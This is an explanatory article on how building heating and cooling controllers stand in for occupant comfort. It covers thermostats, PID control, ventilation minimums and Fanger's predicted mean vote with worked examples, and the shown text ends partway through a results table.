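# Sensor Setpoints and Occupant Comfort as Objectives in Building Control

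## What a building controller is asked to do

Building control is the automatic operation of heating, cooling and ventilation equipment to keep rooms fit for the people in them. A thermostat, the most familiar controller, compares the temperature at a wall with a chosen value and adjusts the equipment to reduce the difference. Large buildings link many such controllers through a central management system. Both arrangements are meant to keep occupants comfortable, but no sensor measures comfort, so engineers have had to choose another quantity to represent it. Over more than a century, their choices have included the temperature at a wall sensor, an index computed from six inputs, the votes of occupants, a term in an optimisation problem and a learned reward. Each choice changed how the equipment behaved and how it could leave people uncomfortable even when it worked as designed.

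### The control loop

A control loop has four parts. A sensor measures some quantity in the room, usually air temperature. A controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the value it is meant to maintain, and turns the difference into a command. An actuator, such as a valve on a hot-water coil or a damper in an air duct, carries out the command. The fourth part is the room, which warms or cools in response. The sensor then measures the change, and the cycle repeats. Because each command depends on the result of the previous one, the loop can correct for disturbances nobody forecast, such as an open door or a crowded meeting, but only if they affect the sensor's reading.

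In *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) use a four-storey college building in Burnaby, British Columbia, as their running example. (HVAC is heating, ventilation and air-conditioning; PID is the standard industrial controller, which reacts to the size of the error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change.) Ten air-handling units serve the building. One supplies seven zones on the fourth floor (six classrooms and an office area), and an electronic valve sets its heating by varying the flow of hot water through a coil. They repeat a definition of a zone as a section of a building for which one controller is enough to determine the heating and cooling required. This definition is practical, but it assumes that the people in the section all need much the same thing.

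### The heat balance of a zone

How quickly a room responds depends on how much heat it stores and how fast it loses heat. The simplest useful model treats the whole zone as a single lump at one temperature. With the symbols simplified, the version that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give is

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{out} - T}{R} + Q_{equip} + Q_{inside} + Q_{sun}$$

On the left, $T$ is the zone temperature and $dT/dt$ its rate of change. $C$ is the thermal capacitance, the amount of heat that raises the zone by one degree. The right-hand side adds up the heat flows into the zone:

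- $(T_{out} - T)/R$ is the flow through walls, windows and roof. It equals the outdoor temperature $T_{out}$ minus the zone temperature, divided by the envelope's resistance $R$ to heat flow, so in winter it is negative.
- $Q_{equip}$ is the heat that the equipment adds, or removes when it is cooling. It is the only term the controller commands.
- $Q_{inside}$ is the heat from people, lights and machines.
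- $Q_{sun}$ is the heat from the sun.

The model's terms come from electric circuits. In *Occupant-Oriented Demand Response with Multi-Zone Thermal Building Control* (2023), a resistor represents a path along which heat flows, and a capacitor represents a store of heat. A model with one of each is called 1R1C, and more detailed versions add more of both, for instance to represent several rooms. *Identifying Grey-box Thermal Models with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) describes the capacitance as the building's inertia against temperature fluctuations.

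To illustrate the equation, suppose it is 2 °C outside and 22 °C inside, the resistance is 0.02 degrees per watt, and the capacitance is 2 million joules per degree. The zone loses 20/0.02 = 1,000 watts through its envelope. If people and machines supply 300 watts and the sun 200, the heating must supply the other 500 to hold the temperature steady. If the heating is switched off, the zone starts to cool at 500/2,000,000 degrees per second, or about 0.9 °C an hour. The product of resistance and capacitance, here 40,000 seconds or about eleven hours, is the time the zone takes to complete about 63% of its fall to a new balance at 12 °C. Because the zone responds this slowly, heat the controller adds now still affects the temperature hours later.

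In practice, engineers estimate the constants from data. *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control* (2026) uses a version without a separate term for people and machines, inside a controller that plans ahead (model predictive control). The study fitted the capacitance, the heat-loss coefficient and a solar parameter to three months of synthetic measurements from a more detailed building simulation, by minimising the root-mean-square error in predicted room temperature.

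The equation is physically sound and is enough to hold a temperature, but it does not represent the occupants. It includes sunlight only as heat that warms the whole zone, and leaves out the sunlight's direct effect on a person. Because it has a single $T$, it also gives a desk by the window the same temperature as a desk by the lifts.

### Comfort and its six factors

ASHRAE, the engineering society whose Standard 55 governs thermal comfort in much professional practice, defines comfort as the "condition of mind that expresses satisfaction with the thermal environment". *Thermal Comfort*, a chapter of the society's handbook, acknowledges that this leaves open what "condition of mind" and "satisfaction" mean, but defends the definition on the ground that people judge comfort by combining physical, physiological and psychological inputs.

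One of the experiments it recounts, from 1965, shows why the definition could hardly be limited to the skin. Subjects put a hand in water between 30 and 38 °C for 30 seconds. When they were overheated, the cooler water felt pleasant and the hotter water very unpleasant. When they were chilled, the reverse was true. Predicting how the water would feel therefore required information about the rest of the body as well as a thermometer reading of the water.

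Comfort is still far from arbitrary. People from very different climates and cultures choose very similar temperatures, the same chapter reports, once clothing, activity, humidity and air movement are alike. Without that regularity there would be little point in engineering for comfort at all. It exists because the body produces heat continuously and has to shed it, and six factors largely determine how easily it can:

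- **Air temperature** governs how much heat the body loses to the air around it.
- **Mean radiant temperature** is the average temperature of the surrounding surfaces, weighted by how much each one is exposed to the body. It governs the exchange of radiant heat.
- **Air speed** matters because moving air carries heat away faster.
- **Humidity** limits how readily sweat evaporates.
- **Activity** sets how much heat the body produces.
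- **Clothing** insulates the body against the loss of that heat.

The first four describe the room and the last two describe the person. ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), the international counterpart to the ASHRAE standard, lists the same six. Fanger's predicted mean vote combines them into one number.

The temperature of the surrounding surfaces affects how warm a person feels about as much as the air temperature does, though it often gets less attention. Under typical office conditions, radiation accounts for 58 to 60% of the heat the body loses by means other than evaporation, according to *Comparison of mean radiant and air temperatures in mechanically-conditioned commercial buildings* (Dawe, Raftery and colleagues, 2019).

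The six factors do not fully determine whether someone is comfortable. A draught, a cold floor, a hot or cold surface to one side, or air that is much warmer at one height than at another can bother someone whose body as a whole is in thermal balance, and ISO treats this local discomfort separately. People also differ, and an addendum to Standard 55 from ASHRAE (2026) suggests a survey question on whether respondents usually feel colder or hotter than others do, partly to find those who would benefit from a personal heater or fan, or from a different seat. ASHRAE's *Standard 55-2020* aims only to specify conditions that 80% of occupants should find acceptable, so a building can comply even if one person in five is unhappy.

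Occupants also act to reduce their own discomfort, and ASHRAE counts taking off a jacket, shifting in a chair, opening a window, changing the thermostat, complaining and leaving as ways of doing so. A lack of complaints may therefore mean that the room is comfortable or that the uncomfortable people have left.

### Why a controller needs a proxy, and how a proxy fails

A control loop needs a number every time it runs, and surveys of occupants can't supply one that often. To judge comfort in an existing building by survey, ASHRAE (2026) now requires at least 50 answers from a population of 100 and 88 from a population of 1,000. Those answers produce one estimate, with a margin of error of ten percentage points at 95% confidence. By contrast, sensors on one rooftop unit that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe log a reading every minute. The designer therefore chooses a proxy, a measurable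 quantity for the controller to regulate in place of comfort itself. The proxy is usually air temperature, and ASHRAE notes that building codes generally consider nothing else.

A proxy is **too narrow** when a controller can satisfy it fully and still miss the goal. For example, a controller can hold the air temperature exactly at its setpoint while direct sun makes one occupant too hot. Better tuning or a more accurate thermometer would not help, because the temperature is already at the setpoint and the reading is correct. The discomfort comes from the sun's radiant heat, which the control loop does not measure.

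An objective is **open-ended** when there is always something more to gain by measuring, controlling or influencing more. An example is an instruction to minimise the discomfort of everyone in the building at every moment. A sensor at each desk would improve the estimate of discomfort, and data on each person's skin temperature would improve it further. Control of the blinds would help reduce discomfort, and so would control of the seating plan. If the controller measured discomfort through survey answers, influencing those answers would also improve its score. The result is expansion, which is growth in what a control system senses, acts on or weighs. Even without a malfunction, designers may cause expansion by adding equipment that serves the objective, or a controller may cause it if its search method finds new ways to raise its score.

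Designing an objective involves two separate decisions, which quantities to count and whether to include a stopping point, past which no further improvement is required. The two faults therefore do not lie on a single scale running from the simple thermostat to total management of the occupants. Many thermostats have a stopping point, a band between a heating setting and a cooling setting. While the temperature stays inside the band, there is nothing to correct and the equipment uses no energy on heating or cooling. An engineer could replace air temperature with a broader measure of warmth and keep the band. Conversely, an instruction to make one sensor's temperature ever steadier counts very little but has no stopping point, so it would always reward finer instruments and faster valves.

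In practice, the two decisions affect each other. The natural way to fix a narrow proxy is to add what it left out, and each addition gives the controller one more thing to sense and perhaps to act on. Whether a wider proxy must also be open-ended is partly a theoretical question, which formal results on incomplete objectives address (see "Narrow and open-ended objectives compared"), and partly a question of what happened when engineers widened theirs.

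### An example office

Consider a single-zone office whose only thermostat reads 22 °C. Relative humidity is 50%, and the air is nearly still, moving at 0.1 metres per second. Everyone has a metabolic rate of 1.2 met and wears clothing with an insulation value of 0.5 clo.

One met is the heat that a person sitting quietly produces per unit of skin area, about 58 watts per square metre. ASHRAE lists typing at 1.1 met and filing while seated at 1.2, so the people in this office are doing ordinary desk work and each gives off roughly 125 watts. The clo is a unit of clothing insulation, equal to 0.155 square metre kelvins per watt. ASHRAE puts typical indoor winter clothing at about 1 clo and trousers with a short-sleeved shirt at 0.57, so 0.5 clo is light summer clothing. Both figures are estimates from a table rather than measurements taken in the room, and the clothing estimate can be off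 by 20% even when the outfit closely matches a listed one.

One of the two desks that matter is deep in the room, where the surrounding surfaces are as warm as the air and the mean radiant temperature is 22 °C. The other is by a sunlit window, where the mean radiant temperature is 28 °C, which includes the effect of direct sun on the person as well as the warm glass and walls. ASHRAE (2016) widened its definition of mean radiant temperature to include direct sun, and allowed designers to assume that it is 2.8 °C above air temperature where the glazing, the shades and the distance from the window meet set limits.

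A gap of 6 °C is large but plausible. Arens, Hoyt and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling the Comfort Effects of Short-Wave Solar Radiation Indoors*, modelled a person seated one metre from a window three metres square. The sun was high, the glass let through 30% of the sunlight, and furniture shaded half the body. Clothing, activity, air speed and humidity were the same as in the example office. The sun raised the mean radiant temperature by 8 °C.

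The window desk is a harder case for the thermostat than most desks. Dawe and colleagues compared 6,593 pairs of radiant and air temperature measurements from 48 office buildings. The median difference was 0.4 °C, and 95% of the differences were 1.6 °C or less. They concluded that measuring air temperature is sufficient in typical offices, and that its variation from place to place and hour to hour probably matters more to occupants than its difference from radiant temperature. Direct sun, as at the window desk, is among the exceptions they discuss.

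Operative temperature puts the air and the radiant surroundings on one scale. It is their average, weighted by how readily the body exchanges heat with each:

$$t_o = \frac{h_c\, t_a + h_r\, \bar{t}_r}{h_c + h_r}$$

Here $t_a$ is air temperature, $\bar{t}_r$ is mean radiant temperature, and $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the coefficients for heat exchange by convection and radiation. When the air moves at less than 0.2 metres per second, the two coefficients are close enough that Dawe and colleagues use the simple mean of the two temperatures. This gives (22 + 22)/2 = 22 °C for the desk deep in the room and (22 + 28)/2 = 25 °C for the window desk.

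| | Desk deep in the room | Desk by the window |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | 22 °C | 22 °C |
| Mean radiant temperature | 22 °C | 28 °C |
| Operative temperature | 22 °C | 25 °C |

ASHRAE's coefficients for a seated person in still air are about 3.1 watts per square metre per degree for convection and 4.7 for radiation. With these values, the calculated temperature at the window desk is slightly higher, at 25.6 °C.

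## Fixed setpoints, from the first thermostats to the energy crisis

The earliest electric room thermostat began as a way to stop classroom interruptions. WSJ Society's *W. S. Johnson First Patented Invention* recounts that when Warren Johnson taught at the State Normal School in Whitewater, Wisconsin, in the late 1870s, the janitor disrupted classes about once an hour to check the temperature. Johnson's patent of July 1883 covered an "electric tele-thermoscope", which the patent text, reproduced by ControlTrends, describes as a device for indicating a room's temperature at some other place. The device, one component of a larger system for controlling the heat, made the janitor's visits unnecessary, but those visits had also given him a chance to notice that the room was stuffy or that the pupils at the back still had their coats on.

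In the 1920s engineers began to base setpoints on experiments. F. C. Houghten and C. P. Yaglou, at the laboratory of a society that later became part of ASHRAE, had people walk between two rooms with different combinations of temperature and humidity and report which felt warmer. Combinations that felt the same formed a line on a chart. Each line had an effective temperature, the temperature of still, saturated air that would feel equally warm. The subjects gave their first impressions on entering, so effective temperature overstated the effect of humidity on people who stayed in a cool room. Designers could use such a chart to choose a setpoint, but thermostats still measured only air temperature.

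Central automation later linked the separate control loops. In the layered arrangement that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe, sensors and valves connect to local controllers, which connect to a central computer, so an operator can put a whole building on a schedule. One experimental facility holds its zones at 21 °C from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and lets them fall to about 15.6 °C at other times. Designers had expanded control so that one system could sense and act on every room, but the objective within each zone stayed the same.

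### On-off control and the deadband

The simplest thermostat switches the heating fully on or fully off. If it did both at exactly 22 °C, the smallest fluctuation would make it switch, so designers leave a gap between the two switching temperatures. With a setpoint of 22 °C and a gap of one degree, the heating comes on at 21 °C and goes off at 22 °C. In between, it stays in its last state. American engineers call this gap the deadband, a word they also use for the wider band between the heating and cooling settings.

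The room temperature swings by more than the gap between the thermostat's on and off points, because hot water in the radiators keeps giving off heat after the switch opens. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues simulated a heated zone with a one-degree gap and found a swing of about 1.7 °C, with an average temperature below the setpoint. A narrower gap reduces the swing but makes the equipment switch more often and wear out sooner.

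### Proportional, integral and derivative control

A valve that can open partway allows smoother control. The PID controller sets its position from the error $e$, the setpoint minus the measured temperature:

$$u = u_0 + K_p\,e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

Here $u$ is the valve opening and $u_0$ its starting value. The constants $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ weight the proportional, integral and derivative terms.

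The same simulation shows what each term contributes. Opening the valve fully would eventually warm the zone by 20 °C, and the proportional term opens it by 40% for each degree of error. Suppose the weather turns 3 °C colder. With the valve fixed, the zone would also end up 3 °C colder. With proportional control alone, the remaining error is

$$e = \frac{3}{1 + 20 \times 0.4} \approx 0.33\ \text{°C}$$

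An error of 0.33 °C opens the valve by a further 13%, which restores about 2.67 °C of the lost warmth. The temperature stays 0.33 °C below the setpoint because, without an error, the proportional term would let the valve close again.

The integral term removes this offset. It keeps opening the valve as long as any error remains, and settles when it alone supplies the extra 15% the colder weather requires. In the simulation, proportional and integral control together let the temperature stray by at most 0.19 °C after the weather changed. Adding the derivative term, which reacts to how fast the temperature is falling, cut this to 0.13 °C. Rooms respond so slowly that engineers usually leave the derivative term out, even in controllers sold as PID.

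The integral term can also make a zone overshoot its setpoint. If the heating shuts down at night while the controller keeps running, the error accumulates uncorrected for hours. In a simulated eight-hour shutdown, the stored error held the valve fully open after the restart, and the zone overshot its setpoint by more than 6 °C. Disabling the controller overnight, or stopping the accumulation once the valve reached its limit, kept the overshoot below 0.5 °C.

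### What a single temperature reading misses

In the example office, the desk by the window stays at an operative temperature of 25 °C no matter how closely a PID controller holds the thermostat to 22 °C. If the thermostat were by the window instead and the sun warmed its sensor to 25 °C, the controller would cool the room until the sensor read 22 °C, and the person at the other desk would be cold. A draught that chills someone's neck may never reach the sensor, and an ordinary thermostat doesn't measure humidity. Wherever the sensor is, two people who sit side by side in different clothes may still disagree about the temperature.

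Discomfort is common in buildings with thermostats. *Genie* (2016), a study of physical and software thermostats, cites a survey of 215 buildings in the United States, Canada and Finland in which 89% failed to meet comfort standards. That figure covers every cause, including faulty equipment and badly chosen setpoints, so it can't show how much of the discomfort comes from relying on one temperature.

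In *Using Thermostats for Indoor Climate Control in Office Buildings*, Kontes, Giannakis and colleagues (2017) simulated two real buildings, chosen as near opposites. One, in Crete, is lightly built and poorly insulated, with radiators for winter and a heat pump in each office for summer. The other, in Kassel, Germany, has heavy walls, triple glazing and heated floors. The team validated both models against sensor data from the buildings. At every time step, they computed the predicted percentage of dissatisfied, an index based on all six comfort factors (see "Fanger's predicted mean vote"). They set the acceptable limit at 15% in Crete and 6% in Kassel.

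The study of the Crete building compared a thermostat that measured air temperature with one that measured operative temperature, over about two weeks in January and two in July. Both used the midpoints of ISO's recommended ranges, 22 °C in winter and 24.5 °C in summer. In winter the operative-temperature thermostat gave better comfort because it supplied extra heat to make up for the walls being colder than the air.

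In summer, the operative thermostat did worse. It overcooled both of the offices that Kontes and colleagues examined, one facing south and one north, while the air thermostat kept them within the limit. They attribute the overcooling to humidity. ISO's summer figure assumes 60%, but the simulated air was at 40 to 48%, and drier air feels cooler. Raising the operative setpoint to 25.5 °C improved comfort in both offices. The air thermostat had done better because two errors partly cancelled: it ignored the warm walls, and its setpoint was too low for such dry air. The operative thermostat accounted for the walls, so the effect of the low setpoint was no longer offset.

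The choice of setpoint mattered at least as much as the choice of sensor. Among the settings compared, the best in winter were 25 °C for air temperature and 24 °C for operative temperature, both well above the recommended 22 °C. In Kassel, where the team tested only an air thermostat in winter, air and operative temperatures coincided. The offices still overheated when sunshine, people and machines added heat.

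Kontes and colleagues conclude that limits on air temperature are not enough to ensure comfort. Their results support this for light buildings but suggest that in heavy ones air temperature is a fair substitute for operative temperature. No occupants took part, so the study compares one proxy for comfort with another.

### Tampering and dummy thermostats

Occupants who can't change a thermostat's setpoint can sometimes change the temperature it reads. Julia Day and colleagues at Washington State University surveyed and interviewed people in more than a dozen high-efficiency buildings. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the behaviour that designers hadn't expected included putting ice lollies on thermostats to force the heating up. The chilled sensor gives a low reading, so the controller adds heat until the reading recovers, however warm the room has become. The interviews establish that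 people do this but not how often.

Some building managers have given occupants a thermostat connected to nothing. When the trade paper ACHR News asked on its website whether readers had ever installed one, 51 of the 70 who replied said yes. One respondent described a woman who heard air hissing inside a steel beam, felt in control and never complained again. ACHR News also described a bank whose vice presidents wanted to control the temperature in their own alcoves. The president couldn't afford the new ductwork and had dummy thermostats installed without telling them.

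The number of dummies is unknown. The 70 readers chose to reply, and a contractor who had fitted only one dummy in a career would have answered yes. A contractors' discussion, *Thermo fraud*, repeats a much larger figure from the *Wall Street Journal*, one specialist's estimate that 90% of office thermostats are dummies.

The anecdotes still give another reason to distrust complaints as a measure of comfort, because a dummy thermostat can reduce them without changing the temperature. It may also make people feel better, since *Genie* notes that control over the thermal environment has a major effect on satisfaction. But the installers counted complaints and did not ask about comfort, so we can't tell from their stories whether people felt better or just gave up complaining.

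### The case for a fixed setpoint

One advantage of a fixed setpoint is its low cost, since it needs only one inexpensive sensor. Kontes and colleagues point out that a comfort index usually requires more sensors and more work to set them up. Dawe and colleagues concluded that the cheaper measurement is adequate in typical offices.

A fixed setpoint is also easy to check. Anyone with a thermometer can see whether the room is at 22 °C, and if it isn't, a technician can look for a stuck valve or faulty sensor. A dispute about whether the controller has correctly weighed humidity against clothing would be much harder to resolve.

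A setpoint is too narrow an objective, but it is bounded, because a controller cannot do better than reach it. Occupants can notice most of its failures, and a person can correct them by changing one number.

### Energy saving and ventilation after 1973

Saving energy became a second aim of building control after the oil crisis of 1973. This aim has no natural stopping point, because a building could nearly always use less energy. One way to save was to let temperatures vary more widely, which field data later helped to justify (see "Field studies and the adaptive comfort model"). Another was to bring in less outdoor air, since the equipment has to heat or cool whatever comes in. A thermostat can't detect that change, because stale air gives the same reading as fresh air at the same temperature. Designers therefore needed a separate limit on how far they could reduce outdoor air, the minimum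 ventilation rate.

Accounts differ on when that minimum fell. Harvard Healthy Buildings' *Recommitting to Ventilation Standards for Healthy Indoor Air Quality* (2025) places the break in 1973, when ASHRAE's first ventilation standard cut an earlier health-based target of 30 cubic feet per minute (cfm) per person by half or more. *Associations of Cognitive Function Scores with Carbon Dioxide* places it in the early 1980s and attributes it largely to energy conservation. The history that Janssen, in *Ventilation for acceptable indoor air quality*, gave in 1989 as chairman of the committee revising the standard helps to reconcile them:

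- **1973:** The standard listed a minimum and a higher recommended rate for each use of a room. The lowest minimum was 5 cfm per person (2.5 litres per second), and the recommended rate for most such "clean" uses was 7 to 10 cfm.
- **1975:** ASHRAE's first energy standard told designers to use the minimums.
- **1981:** The revised ventilation standard set separate rates for smoking and non-smoking spaces. For offices these were 20 and 5 cfm.
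- **1989:** The next revision dropped the distinction and raised the lowest minimum to 15 cfm.

The 5 cfm figure predates the main push for energy savings, which turned it from a minimum into a design value. The 1981 rules made it even easier to save on ventilation. Some designers averaged the two office rates according to the share of smokers, which could halve the intended air supply. Others assumed that a speculative building would be smoke-free and bought smaller cooling equipment, so later tenants who smoked had too little air.

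The minimum ventilation rate was based mainly on body odour. According to *Rationale for Ventilation Rate Requirements in ASHRAE Standard 62-1999* (2000), 5 cfm per person is enough for 80% of people who have already adapted to the odour in a room, but not for people who have just walked in. Janssen cites research showing that more than 20% of these visitors would notice an unpleasant odour at 5 cfm, and that satisfying them took 15 cfm. Much of the increase in 1989 therefore came from deciding to satisfy visitors as well as occupants.

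Janssen's committee also considered infections at four US Army training centres, where recruits in energy-efficient barracks had at least 45% more respiratory illness than those in older ones. Janssen calculated that the newer barracks supplied only 1.8 cfm of outdoor air per person. That is well below even the 5 cfm minimum, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether 5 cfm was safe. ASHRAE (1989) acknowledged in its standard that good air and low energy use "appear to imply a compromise", but in simulations of an office in 13 North American cities, going from 5 to 20 cfm raised energy operating costs by less than 5%.

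Office workers' complaints in this period became known as sick building syndrome, a group of symptoms such as headache, fatigue and irritated eyes, nose or throat that people associate with being in a particular building. Most of the evidence links these symptoms to low ventilation. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Ventilation Rates and Sick Building Syndrome Symptoms* describes a review in which 20 of 27 studies found significantly more of at least one symptom at lower rates. *Quantitative relationship of sick building syndrome symptoms with ventilation rates* (Fisk, Mirer and Mendell, 2009) pooled the usable data and estimated that symptoms become about 23% more common when ventilation falls from roughly 21 to 11 cfm per person, with a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 32%. The estimate is based on only eight studies, several of which were surveys comparing different groups of workers,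 who may have differed in other ways.

Experiments give weaker support. In *The Effect of Varying Levels of Outdoor Ventilation on Symptoms*, Menzies, Tamblyn and colleagues switched the outdoor air supply in two Montreal office buildings between 20 and 50 cfm per person, in random order over six weeks. Neither the 740 participants nor the researchers who assessed them knew the setting, and symptoms did not differ between the two settings. This is good evidence against large benefits above 20 cfm, but the study didn't test the old minimum.

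Three later chamber trials, which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also reviews, came closer to it. One found more headache, fatigue and difficulty thinking clearly at 3.8 cfm than at 15, though only some of the differences were statistically significant. Another found slightly more fatigue at 4.9 cfm than at 60. The third compared 5.5 with 18 cfm and found no benefit from the higher rate. All three were small, exposed people for only a few hours at a time, and kept pollution from furnishings low, so they may understate the effect in a real office.

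On this evidence, cutting ventilation to 5 cfm probably made symptoms more common, but by an unknown amount. The laboratory warns against applying its version of the pooled curve below 10 cfm. There is stronger evidence that people entering a space ventilated at 5 cfm noticed an unpleasant smell. *On the Development of Health-Based Ventilation Guidelines* finds that current standards still mostly address odour and perceived air quality. In 2024 a group of more than 40 experts proposed a health-based rate of 30 cfm per person, the same rate engineers had used a century earlier.

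## Fanger's predicted mean vote

Around 1970 the Danish engineer P. O. Fanger published the predicted mean vote (PMV). It estimates the average rating that a large group of people in the same conditions would give on a seven-point scale, from -3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). Because PMV combines all six comfort factors, it is a much broader proxy for comfort than air temperature, and it still has a definite target of zero.

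### Heat balance and thermal load

In steady conditions, the body has to lose heat as fast as it produces it. Fanger's heat balance includes six routes of heat loss: water vapour diffusing through the skin, sweat evaporating from it, the moisture in exhaled breath, the warmth of that breath, radiation to surrounding surfaces, and convection to the air.

A balance is not enough for comfort, since someone can lose exactly as much heat as they produce while sweating heavily. ASHRAE's *Chapter 9. Thermal Comfort* notes that people are comfortable in only a narrow part of the range in which their bodies can keep the balance. Fanger therefore needed to know how warm the skin of comfortable people is and how much they sweat. According to *Finding the temperature people actually want*, he used chamber experiments that had measured both in people who considered themselves comfortable at various levels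 of activity. A straight line summarised each result:

$$t_{skin} = 35.7 - 0.028\,(M - W)$$

$$Q_{sweat} = 0.42\,[(M - W) - 58.15]$$

Here $M$ is the metabolic rate in watts per square metre of skin, and $W$ is the part that goes into mechanical work, which is zero for desk work. Active people are comfortable with cooler skin and more sweat than people at rest. For someone at 1.2 met (69.8 watts per square metre), the lines give a skin temperature of 33.7 °C and 4.9 watts per square metre of heat lost by sweating.

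The **thermal load** on a person in some other room is the heat they produce minus the heat they would lose if they kept that skin temperature and sweat rate. The room suits them when the load is zero. If the load is negative, they would lose heat faster than they produce it, so a real body reduces blood flow to the skin and the skin cools. If the load is positive, the skin warms and the body sweats more.

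Fanger assumed that how warm or cold people feel depends on the thermal load on their bodies and on their activity. According to *Thermal comfort models*, a guide from ESRU, an energy research group at the University of Strathclyde, the major limitation of PMV is that it fixes skin temperature and sweating at their comfortable values. Someone who is cold has skin below the comfortable temperature, so the calculation becomes more hypothetical the further a room is from neutral.

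### Fitting the load to votes

Physics gives the load, but only people can say how a load feels. Most of the votes came from American students. Roelofsen, Jansen and Vink (2021), in *A larger statistical basis and a wider application area*, describe the experiments:

- **Nevins and colleagues (1966)** tested 360 men and 360 women in groups of ten. The subjects sat still at 18.9 to 27.8 °C and a relative humidity of 15 to 85%.
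- **McNall and colleagues (1967)** tested 210 men and 210 women at three higher levels of activity, from 1.6 to 2.7 met. The most active group worked in rooms as cool as 12.2 °C.
- **Fanger** repeated the sedentary experiments with 128 Danish students and 128 elderly Danes.

The American students wore a standard uniform with an insulation value of 0.6 clo and spent three hours in constant conditions. The groups total 1,396 people, although Carlucci, Erba and colleagues report 1,296 in *ASHRAE Likelihood of Dissatisfaction*.

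For each of the four activity levels, Fanger related the average vote to temperature and then converted temperature into thermal load. He read off how steeply the vote changed with the load near neutral, which gave four slopes. Plotted against metabolic rate, they seemed to fall and then rise again. Fanger thought a rise unlikely and drew an exponential curve that keeps falling. He ran it through the sedentary point, which had far more subjects behind it than the others. The curve is

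$$\text{slope} = 0.303\,e^{-0.036M} + 0.028$$

At 1.2 met the slope is 0.053, so an imbalance of about 19 watts per square metre shifts the average vote by one step. At 2.7 met the same shift takes about 34 watts per square metre.

Because Fanger took the slopes at neutral, PMV extends them as straight lines into conditions where they may not hold. In a later experiment by Rohles, with 1,600 students at 15.6 to 36.7 °C, PMV was close to the average vote at 25.6 °C (0.01 compared with -0.09). At 36.7 °C the average vote was 2.93, while PMV was 4.04, which is above the top of the scale.

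Roelofsen and colleagues refitted the curve to Rohles's data and cut the average deviation from those votes from 0.46 to 0.12. Because the new curve was fitted to those same votes, this is weak evidence that it would predict other people's votes better. They also found two apparent errors in Fanger's handling of the higher activity levels. At one level, he seems to have used only the men's results.

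Using one equation for everybody requires people to have similar preferences, and chamber experiments suggested that they do. ASHRAE recounts that Fanger tested people who had just flown in from the tropics, workers who had spent at least a year in a cold meat-packing plant, and people who swam in the sea every day in winter. Their preferred temperatures differed only slightly. Preferences did not differ between older and younger subjects and barely differed between men and women. An individual's preferred temperature varied from day to day with a standard deviation of about 0.6 °C.

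These results are good evidence about the temperature people choose when their clothing and activity are alike, but weaker evidence about what they will accept at work or at home, where they can change clothes or open a window. Surveys in real buildings later found sizeable errors in PMV (see "Field studies and the adaptive comfort model").

### The full equation

ISO's *Moderate thermal environments* (1984), the first edition of the international standard on PMV, gives the index as the slope multiplied by the load. With the heat flows written separately, it is

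$$PMV = \left(0.303\,e^{-0.036M} + 0.028\right) L$$

$$L = (M - W) - Q_{vapour} - Q_{sweat} - Q_{moist} - Q_{dry} - Q_{rad} - Q_{conv}$$

$L$ is the thermal load, and every heat flow is in watts per square metre of skin:

- $Q_{vapour} = 0.00305\,[5733 - 6.99\,(M - W) - p_a]$ is the loss by water vapour diffusing through the skin. $p_a$ is the pressure of water vapour in the air, in pascals.
- $Q_{sweat} = 0.42\,[(M - W) - 58.15]$ is the loss by sweating at the comfortable rate.
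- $Q_{moist} = 0.000017\,M\,(5867 - p_a)$ is the loss through moisture in the breath.
- $Q_{dry} = 0.0014\,M\,(34 - t_a)$ is the loss through warming the inhaled air, which has temperature $t_a$.
- $Q_{rad} = 3.96 \times 10^{-8} f_{cl}\,[(t_{cl} + 273)^4 - (\bar{t}_r + 273)^4]$ is the loss by radiation from clothing at temperature $t_{cl}$ to surroundings at mean radiant temperature $\bar{t}_r$.
- $Q_{conv} = f_{cl}\,h_c\,(t_{cl} - t_a)$ is the loss by convection from the clothing to the air.

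The factor $f_{cl}$ accounts for the larger surface area of a clothed body. It is $1.00 + 1.290\,I_{cl}$ for clothing insulation $I_{cl}$ up to 0.078 m²·K/W (about 0.5 clo), and $1.05 + 0.645\,I_{cl}$ above that. The convection coefficient $h_c$ is the larger of $2.38\,|t_{cl} - t_a|^{0.25}$, for still air, and $12.1\sqrt{v}$, for air moving past the body at $v$ metres per second.

That leaves the temperature of the clothing's outer surface. It is the comfortable skin temperature minus the drop across the clothes:

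$$t_{cl} = 35.7 - 0.028\,(M - W) - I_{cl}\,(Q_{rad} + Q_{conv})$$

The two heat flows on the right depend on $t_{cl}$, so a program starts from a guess and recalculates $t_{cl}$ until it converges. ISO printed such a program in Fortran in 1984 and said that users could adapt it for a programmable pocket calculator.

### The percentage dissatisfied

An average vote of zero could come from a room full of contented people or from one where half are hot and half are cold. Fanger's second index, the predicted percentage of dissatisfied (PPD), estimates the spread:

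$$PPD = 100 - 95\,e^{-(0.03353\,PMV^4 + 0.2179\,PMV^2)}$$

Anyone who votes -3, -2, +2 or +3 counts as dissatisfied. At a PMV of zero the exponential equals one, so PPD is 100 - 95 = 5%. It rises to about 10% at a PMV of ±0.5 and 26% at ±1. According to ISO, at a PMV of zero, 55% of people vote neutral and another 40% vote slightly cool or slightly warm.

Fanger chose a definition of dissatisfaction that counts someone who votes "slightly cool" as satisfied even if they would like more heating, and someone who votes "warm" as dissatisfied even if they enjoy a warm room.

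The 5% floor comes from differences between people. Once a controller has brought PMV to zero, it can't lower PPD any further, however precisely it regulates the room. An instruction to leave nobody dissatisfied would have no such stopping point, and identifying the remaining 5% would help the controller carry it out.

### The example office

The thermostat in the example office reads 22 °C for both desks, and each person produces 69.8 watts of heat per square metre. The table below shows the results of ISO's equation, with the other conditions unchanged. The last column shows the results for the desk deep in the room when the person there adds a jacket. Heat flows are rounded and given in watts per square metre.

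| | Desk deep in the room | Desk by the window | Desk deep in the room, with jacket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.5 clo | 0.5 clo | 1.0 clo |
| Mean radiant temperature | 22 °C | 28 °C | 22 °C |
| Loss through vapour, sweat and breath | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Loss by radiation | 32.2 | 10.3 | 23.2 |
| Loss by convection | 29.6 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
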